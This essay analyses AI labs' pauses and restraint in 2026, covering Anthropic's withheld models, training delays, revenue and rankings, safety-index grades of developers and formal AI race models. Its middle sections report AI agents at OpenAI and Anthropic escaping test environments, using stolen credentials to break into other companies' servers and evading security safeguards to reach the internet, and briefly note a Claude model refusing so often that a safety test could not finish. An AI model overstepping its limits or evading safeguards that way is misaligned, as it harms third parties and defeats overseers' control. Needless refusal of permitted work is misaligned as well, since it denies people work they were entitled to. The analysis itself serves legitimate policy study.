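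Anthropic may also have sacrificed less than it appeared to by holding back Mythos Preview, since it was short of computing power that spring and might have struggled to offer the model widely anyway.

### Nineteen days without the best model

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Kahn reports that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said the same technique would produce similar results with other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such order.

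In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and at the end of the month it also eased the controls on Fable, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Of the episodes, this was the fairest test of what happens when only one developer is held back, because Anthropic had neither chosen the timing nor prepared for it, and its competitors could keep selling. For 19 days, OpenAI had the highest-scoring model on sale, by Epoch's index. When Fable 5 returned, it was again the best model on the market by Epoch's later scores, and Anthropic stayed first until September. At the start of that month, Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, led OpenAI's best model by five points on Artificial Analysis's index.

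Some customers canceled during the withdrawal, but the effect on revenue is hard to see. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculated from the company's prospectus that third-quarter revenue was about $16.9 billion. Combining that figure with growth rates of 144% for the second quarter and 47% for the third gives the following estimates.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on the quarter before |
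|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – |
| Second | $11.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Third | $16.9 billion | $5.4 billion |

Nearly all of the withdrawal fell in the second quarter, when revenue grew fastest. In the third quarter, Anthropic added less revenue than in the previous quarter for the first time. Customers who left in June would have reduced sales from July onwards, so the withdrawal may have contributed to that slowdown. A period when Anthropic's models compared less well with others is at least as good an explanation.

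Quarterly revenue is also too coarse a measure to settle the matter. The withdrawal covered about a fifth of the second quarter. If Anthropic had lost a tenth of its sales during that time, revenue for the quarter would have been only 2% lower, which would be impossible to detect while revenue was more than doubling. Customers had also had only three days to start relying on Fable 5, and they could return to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. Losing a model they had built their products on for a year would have been much worse.

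Kahn suggested at the time that the order might discourage investors from buying Anthropic shares, since they would wonder whether the company could stay at the frontier if the government kept singling it out. Five months later, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record.

The withdrawal's effect on research is less clear. Because the order covered foreign employees, some of Anthropic's researchers may have temporarily lost access to the company's best model. But Anthropic had Fable 5.1 ready by 1 September, so any damage was probably brief.

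### Two companies pause in the same summer

The next pauses, by OpenAI and Anthropic, affected training itself. They came after AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and gained unauthorised access to computer systems.

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. In this training, a model attempts tasks in simulated environments and learns from its scores. Anthropic disclosed on 1 September that it had stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk environments. That pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents the company had reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

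The two pauses therefore probably overlapped. If the two leading companies lose about the same amount of time, the gap between them hardly changes, so the events of August can't show what either would have lost by pausing alone. The companies also continued training that they considered safer.

Later in September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). That same month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch's index, even though the company had paused some of its training in August. This is not strong evidence that pausing is harmless, because a model released in September owes most of its ability to training that finished earlier. An August pause would mainly affect later models. OpenAI's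 next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and ranked second on Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap could reflect the pauses or just the normal back-and-forth between the two companies.

If slowing the two leaders helps the third-place developer, Google should have gained ground that autumn, and it did. In mid-August its best released model was five months behind the frontier on Epoch's index, and by late October Gemini 4 had cut the lag to about seven weeks.

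The pauses can explain only part of that gain. If leaders stop completely for a month, a follower that keeps its usual pace gains one month on them. Google gained more than three months, though OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped only some of their training for a few weeks. Google had also been working on Gemini 4 since well before August, and its August score had understated its position. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap. Even so, Google's recovery shows how quickly a third company can gain ground when two leaders slow down.

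### Amodei's two essays

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for the change of mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the summer's incidents suggested that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), whereas they could learn a lot from current models.

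Amodei proposed three steps in the essay. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and the essay did not by itself stop any training.

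In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He again rejected a full stop, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that the technology has great benefits and can be built safely.

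Anthropic announced several other measures with the delay:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some of the most senior people on the teams that build its models.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei called this waiting period an experiment that might grow longer.

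During the 14 days, staff may still use the new model for safety, security and alignment work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). The delay did not affect the Claude models already on sale, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so customers had no immediate reason to leave.

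Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening that day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.9% (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Other things were moving the price as well, so the rise doesn't show that markets reward restraint. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Investors may also have thought that the delay would cost the company very little. At a minimum, the announcement did not cause investors to rush their money to Anthropic's rivals.

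Outsiders could not easily tell how much Anthropic was giving up by pausing pre-training. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes suggested that the company might have just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. That is plausible, since Fable 5.2 had come out earlier in November. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that someone would expose the company if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic has also begun working with the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September, who might be able to check.

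### Why six weeks may cost only three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pre-training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research paused as soon as possible.

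The estimate is so small because research continues while the training run is delayed. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas, use their existing models as assistants and improve those models with reinforcement learning. The chips reserved for the delayed run can do other work. When the run starts in January, it can use any better methods the researchers have found since November, so the resulting model should be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

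What Anthropic does lose is six weeks of help from the new model. A rough calculation shows how much that might matter. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction *g*, and that it arrives *D* days late. Researchers miss *g* × *D* days' worth of work at the old speed, and once they have the model they make it up at the new speed. The lasting delay is then

days lost = D × g ÷ (1 + g)

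| How much faster the new model makes research | Days lost from a 42-day delay |
|---|---|
| 6% | 2 |
| 25% | 8 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 100% | 21 |

In this simplified version, the AI Futures Project's figure corresponds to a gain of about 6%. The new generation of models should be compared with what Anthropic's current models will have become by then, after further reinforcement learning and with better methods, so the gain is less surprisingly low than it seems. If the new model made research 50% faster, the delay would set Anthropic back two weeks. Even if it doubled the speed of research, Anthropic would be only three weeks behind where it would have been.

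The group's work on another proposal supports the idea that pre-training accounts for only part of AI progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. He acknowledged that such limits would miss advances made outside pre-training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judged that the idea would help, but less than other ways of slowing down.

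The 14-day waiting period has a larger effect in these forecasts, if Anthropic keeps to it the whole time AI is taking over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

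A two-week wait to use each new frontier model slows research more than a single two-week delay because it recurs with every model. Each model's help arrives two weeks late, which delays the next model too. Five waits would add up to 70 days if all research stopped during them, but the total delay is shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These forecasts come from one model and have wide ranges of uncertainty. The forecasters would like far longer delays, so they have little reason to make Anthropic's measures look better than they are. The estimate for the pre-training delay also leaves out the effect of moving more than 100 technical employees, several of them senior, off the teams that build the models. That move could slow Anthropic more than the delay itself.

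Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. Starting pre-training later could delay Anthropic's next big product by up to six weeks. On Epoch's index, rivals have typically taken 96 days to match the leading model, so six weeks is more than two-fifths of the usual lead. Anthropic could therefore lose sales and a place in the rankings, even if the delay barely changed when it first had a dangerous capability. In that case, the delay would do little to help a rival reach that capability first, but it would also give the world very little extra time. Most of the benefit would have to come from how much Anthropic improves its security and alignment before January.

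In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. Gould and Bostock point out that these proposals would not provide anywhere near that much time, even with the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to require.

### Why long pauses remain untested

By November Anthropic had withheld a model, lost access to two others for 19 days and stopped some of its training for several weeks, yet it still ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index. Its argument that slowing down would let less careful rivals take the lead is therefore a weak reason never to pause briefly. The least careful developers did not set the pace in any of these cases, and the company that overtook Anthropic in September had also been slowing down.

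But rankings are no better than revenue at detecting a short pause. The frontier advances 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so a company that stopped all progress for two weeks would fall about half a point behind, and one that stopped for six weeks would fall 1.6 points behind. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the summer was 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. The real pauses stopped only part of each company's work, so their effect was probably smaller still. The scores would have looked much the same whether the pauses did a little harm or none.

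Companies also choose when to pause, and they are most likely to do so when it hurts them least, such as just after releasing a model or when they can't serve more customers anyway. Anthropic announced its November delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had plenty of cash. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. That may be true, but such sacrifices are hard for outsiders to see when the company's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. A company with less money, or one whose model was already falling behind, might not have recovered so easily.

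Above all, the pauses were short compared with the time rivals need to catch up. A developer with a three-month lead would expect to stay ahead after a three-week pause, so the fact that it did is no evidence against the claim that slowing it would hand the frontier to rivals. The longest restriction on a product for the general public lasted about two months and did not apply to research. The effects of the November delay will appear only in 2027.

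A long pause would also give suppliers and customers time to withdraw. SpaceX has to give 90 days' notice before taking back the chips it rents to Anthropic, and large customers need time to rebuild their products around another model. How long people expect a pause to last matters too. In November, staff and investors heard that training would probably resume in January, so most had little reason to leave. If Anthropic announced an open-ended halt, some might leave in the first week, and the effects could be quite different from those of a six-week delay even before six weeks had passed.

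How much room Anthropic has for a longer pause is disputed. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that the company's real plan is to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research, and it expects that lead to be less than a month. A company in that position could not stop all its research for a season without losing first place, even if it had come through the pauses of 2026 well. AI research has also sped up. ABC News reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. Six weeks of lost progress would therefore leave a company about as far behind in capability as 12 weeks would have in 2025.

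A company could also make its pause conditional instead of choosing between a brief pause and an indefinite one. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier developer stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if the pause does not lead others to pause. The experience of 2026 suggests that a leading company could withstand such a pause for a few weeks. Deciding when to give up would be difficult. Irving acknowledges that companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' actions, which they are not used to doing. If Anthropic's lead is as short as CA23 thinks, it would have to decide within a month.

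## Are the likely successors less careful?

If Anthropic had stopped in late 2026, OpenAI would have been the company most likely to take its place, since the two were already level on Epoch's index. Google was a month or two behind, while xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot would probably have needed a pause of several months to catch up. For a short pause, Anthropic's argument therefore depends mostly on whether OpenAI and Google are less careful than Anthropic.

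### How reviewers grade the developers

The broadest public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent out a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A (4 points) to F (0 points) in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas.

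| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
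| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic came first, but its lead over OpenAI was only 0.38 points, a little over a third of a full letter grade. Its lead over xAI was more than five times as large.

Going by the letter grades, about three-fifths of Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI comes from governance and information sharing. OpenAI was slightly ahead in risk assessment. The two companies got the same grade for existential safety, which covers plans, research and internal controls for models that match or exceed human abilities. This area is the most relevant to Anthropic's argument, and reviewers thought every company was doing badly in it.

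The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI has been stable. In December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) scored Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and xAI 1.17. Over the next half year, xAI's distance from Anthropic grew from 1.5 points to 2.

A second set of ratings covers only companies' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit SaferAI, judged 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Like the index, the scores show Anthropic and OpenAI close together, but they place Google much nearer to xAI than to either of them. The scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

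### OpenAI

OpenAI does well on testing. Two of the index's reviewers thought it covered the broadest range of risks, and the Future of Life Institute credited it with a diverse set of outside testers. One reviewer complained that Anthropic had no independent audit and little outside testing.

However, OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished only after some period of broad use inside the company. Testing before release is early enough if the danger is that customers will misuse a model, but a model that escapes control while doing AI research could cause harm before the testers have reported. No other company disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so OpenAI may just have been more open about a common practice.

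Decisions about safety at OpenAI also depend heavily on its executives, who can override its Safety Advisory Group. The Next Web lists the safety teams that OpenAI has closed. In 2023 the company promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but it dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Reorganisations are weak evidence, since the same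 people may continue the same work elsewhere. Leike's complaint is stronger evidence because he had co-led one of the teams.

At the start of October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It did not say what the information was.

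The researchers described their firings in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident that summer. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

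Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company that guards dangerous technology needs to control its secrets, and a careful one might dismiss people for leaking them. But outside evaluators can only find problems if staff talk to them freely, and the three researchers fear that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. That would make OpenAI less likely to catch its own mistakes, even if the dismissals were justified.

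Anthropic has the better record here, though not a perfect one. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not lived up to their policies, but did not say this of Anthropic. However, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, which summarises a critic's post, includes the allegation that Anthropic hid clauses in severance agreements to stop former staff from criticising it. The critic says Anthropic backed down only after a public outcry over similar clauses at OpenAI.

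### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind scores slightly below OpenAI on the index. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before its models reach the danger thresholds in its framework, and in April 2026 it added another set of capability levels to track. Reviewers liked the framework's growing coverage of misaligned models and internal use. They were less satisfied with its enforcement, because Google has no formal audit and they could not tell which body inside the company could halt a release against executives' wishes.

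Google's safeguards against misuse also looked weaker than its overall grade suggests. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up against its attacks, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 did not. On this measure OpenAI is closer to Anthropic than Google is, so a pause that put Google in front would make more of a difference than one that put OpenAI in front.

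Meta rose from sixth to fourth on the index. It published a more detailed safety framework and now pays outsiders who find flaws that could lead to catastrophe. But its board has no stated power over model releases. Reviewers also marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

xAI is the American developer that best fits Anthropic's warning about the weakest protections. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. xAI has published danger thresholds, but nothing in its framework says what happens to a model that crosses one, and it gave no results on how well its models can do AI research. Reviewers also cited reports of people using Grok to make sexual images of minors. xAI did not answer the survey this time, so part of its low score may reflect silence. Missing paperwork can't explain the images, or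 how easily FAR.AI got past Grok's safeguards.

### The Chinese developers

The index has no grade for Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was the strongest Chinese model of the summer. The institute chose companies partly from the Arena rankings of 11 April, three months before K3 came out. The best evidence of how careful Moonshot is comes from the British and American testing agencies, which found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

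None of the three Chinese companies on the index had published a safety framework. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams. The institute attributes much of the companies' grades to Chinese regulation, and it gave reviewers a summary of those rules so they would not mark companies down merely for working under a different system. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey.

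Z.ai's models show how little an overall grade can reveal about a particular risk. SaferAI gave the company's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusing everything also has drawbacks, since defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. This is why the index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced in December also rewards models for answering harmless requests. But an open-weight model that refuses nothing offers no protection against misuse.

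Anthropic is therefore much more careful than its Chinese rivals about preventing misuse. It is harder to compare how careful they are about loss of control, because the Chinese companies publish little about how they supervise models internally.

### The case that Anthropic is hardly different

The events of summer 2026 cast more doubt on the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI than any grade did. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Anthropic also disclosed incidents, and the two companies' announcements came about a week apart. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #79* that agents from both companies had hacked into other companies from internal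 environments that were supposed to be secure.

The two developers with the best safety grades made similar mistakes in the same summer. Both disclosed them and later paused some training. The incidents show that Anthropic's extra care was not enough to prevent this kind of failure. They don't show that the two companies are equally careful, because a less careful developer might have more or worse incidents over a longer period.

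Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic in September. PBS (2026) reports Coxon's view that both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Few people have seen both from the inside, so Coxon's view deserves more weight than most outside criticism, but it is still one person's judgement.

The broadest attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI after warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the center's charges that Anthropic promotes self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitment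 to pause on its own, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. They included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin.

The statement's organisers write that Anthropic "and its rivals" are all racing, and they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. The statement does not claim that OpenAI or xAI would be safer in the lead. The signatories are unlikely to share a view on who should lead, since they range from people who want AI development stopped to people who want it to go as fast as possible.

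Three leaders of the Future of Life Institute signed, including its founder, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre. So did David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers for the index. The institute had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. The ranking and the signatures are consistent, since a C+ can be the highest grade and still be far too low for the job. Anthropic may well be more careful than its competitors, but the difference may still be too small to matter, and Anthropic's argument doesn't separate these two points.

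The index's reviewers came close to that position. They found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for existential safety, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. If controlling a very capable model takes methods nobody has yet, a company with better documents and more candid reports could fail in the same way as the others.

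Other critics think Anthropic is careful about the wrong things. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, argues that its policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from present models, citing ordinary chatbot errors. This criticism matters for Anthropic's reputation, but it matters less for judging which developer would best handle a catastrophic capability, because that task calls for a focus on catastrophe.

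### What Anthropic can say for itself

Anthropic defended itself after Coxon's resignation by citing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that it claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Independent evidence supports the claim on misuse. FAR.AI's attacks failed against Claude, and Anthropic had the highest grade for current harms. But GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood the attacks, so Anthropic's safeguards do little to set it apart from OpenAI.

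Anthropic has a better case on openness. It publishes a description of how its models should behave and the standing instructions it gives them. Its framework defines risk levels in more detail than any other, names an officer responsible for the framework and provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. These practices let outsiders notice when Anthropic breaks a promise. Critics of version 3.0 of the framework could compare it line by line with the company's earlier promises, which they could not do for a company that had published none.

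Anthropic's sacrifices are stronger evidence still, because an insincere company would be less willing to make them. In 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview, postponed its next pre-training run, and lost its Pentagon business rather than drop its limits on military use. But OpenAI also held back some of its training that year, so this record distinguishes Anthropic more clearly from xAI or Meta than from OpenAI. Anthropic's military work counts against it. Reviewers criticised a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and Amodei conceded that Anthropic did not know how the military had used the model.

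This evidence suggests a modest gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, a somewhat larger one between Anthropic and Google, and a wide one between Anthropic and xAI or the Chinese companies. The gap with OpenAI has probably grown since June because of the dismissals in October and Anthropic's delay in November, which the reviewers could not take into account.

### What a grade can't measure

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, which left it freer to carry on in a dangerous situation. Its grade for safety frameworks still rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, apparently because the new policy was more detailed. The reviewers had noticed the change, and one thought it had undermined such frameworks across the industry. The grades are not perfectly comparable, because the panel gained a member between the two editions.

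Any rating based on documents can misjudge how careful a company is. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to take companies' reports as true, and that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. It could not assess how well developers protect their models' weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this. It also warns that it may undervalue safety culture. Both security and safety culture could matter a great deal when a company discovers that it has a dangerous model. The outcome may then depend on whether a worried engineer speaks up, and on whether a manager listens even though a competitor is two months behind.

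The index's overall score also averages six areas that cover largely unrelated things, such as watermarks, users' privacy and control of dangerous models. A company can raise that score by improving on any of them. Disclosure can make a careful company look worse. Anthropic and OpenAI reported break-ins by their agents, whereas a developer that monitored its agents less closely might never have discovered one.

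It is also not known how much safer a developer with a higher grade is. No company has yet had to handle a model that could cause a global catastrophe on its own, so nobody can check whether developers with a B fail less often than those with an F. The grades are best treated as a rough ranking, with little information about how much the companies differ in safety.

### The next-best developer or the least careful one

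Even so, an invented exchange rate shows how much depends on who the successor is. Suppose that each point on the index lowers a developer's chance of mishandling a dangerous capability by five percentage points. Suppose also that a pause takes 30 points of the chance of being first away from Anthropic, as in the earlier example, and gives them all to one rival. The rise in total risk is then

0.3 × 5 × (Anthropic's score − the rival's score)

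| Successor | Points behind Anthropic on the index | Rise in total risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.34 | 2.0 |
| Z.ai | 1.78 | 2.7 |
| xAI | 2.01 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek | 2.19 | 3.3 |

A different exchange rate would multiply every figure in the last column by the same factor, so the transfer effect would still be about five times as large if xAI took over as it would be if OpenAI did.

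In practice, several companies would share the gain. If OpenAI got 70% of what Anthropic lost, Google 25% and xAI 5%, total risk would rise by about 0.8 points. xAI would account for a fifth of that increase despite its small share, so the least careful developer can matter even when it is unlikely to win. But the increase is only about a quarter of what it would be if xAI got everything Anthropic lost. Anthropic's warning that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace describes the worst case on the list, which was improbable in late 2026 for a pause of a few weeks or months. That case becomes more plausible the longer a pause lasts, and even more so if OpenAI and Google also stop while xAI and the Chinese companies continue.

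The calculation assumes that safety improves steadily with each point. If safety instead depends on meeting some minimum standard, and Anthropic barely meets it while its rivals fall short, losing the lead even to OpenAI would be a disaster. If no developer meets the standard, the transfer effect is zero.

Anthropic's own chance of mishandling the capability also limits how much risk a pause could add. If that chance were 10%, a successor could be up to 90 points worse, so shifting 30 points of probability to that successor could add up to 27 points of risk. If the chance were 90%, a successor could be at most 10 points worse, and the same shift could add at most three points. People who think Anthropic is likely to fail therefore have little reason to worry about who would replace it, and the argument against a unilateral pause is most persuasive to those who already trust the company.

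Some of the signatories also fear that a developer might keep perfect control of its models and use them to gain power over everyone else, a danger that careful engineering would not reduce. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Tests of a model's safeguards have no bearing on that risk, and a company's publications have little. Limits on what a company's leaders can do matter more. Anthropic's B for governance is better than OpenAI's C, but Anthropic's founders still hold a majority of the votes on most matters.

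## What do formal models of AI races say about one side holding back?

The calculations so far held each developer's level of care fixed and varied only the chance of being first. In formal race models, developers choose how careful to be, and competition affects that choice. These models can therefore show when one side's restraint makes a rival more careful and when it only helps the rival win.

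### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model, extended by several later ones, in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. The team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

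A team values its own safe success at 1, another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. An agreement to share the winner's profits, the idea behind *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), should lower *e*.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by a gap Δ and picks safety *s₁*. To overtake it, the follower must choose a safety level just below *s₁* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s₁* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s₁*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

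s₁ − Δ > (1 − e)s₁, or s₁ > Δ ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety to *s₁* = Δ ÷ *e*, the gap divided by enmity, or to full safety if the gap is larger than *e*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. Disaster is more likely when the race is close. With enmity of 0.8, a gap of 0.1 leads to a safety level of 0.125 and an 87.5% chance of disaster, while a gap of 0.6 leads to a safety level of 0.75 and a 25% chance.

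Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over capabilities drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A large µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for µ = 2 and full enmity.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

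Adding teams increases the danger in all three rows. It can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team taking desperate risks is then unlikely to win. More information also tends to increase the danger, since a team that learns a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. At lower enmity, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

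### If the leader commits to more safety

Armstrong and colleagues did not focus on what happens if one team credibly announces that it will be safer than the equilibrium level, but the answer follows from their model. Once *s₁* is above Δ ÷ *e*, the follower overtakes. The follower still prefers safety to danger, so it lowers its safety level only as far as it needs to win, to just under *s₁* − Δ. The table uses an enmity of 0.8.

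| Gap | Leader's safety | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 (equilibrium) | Leader | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Follower | 0.1 | 90% |
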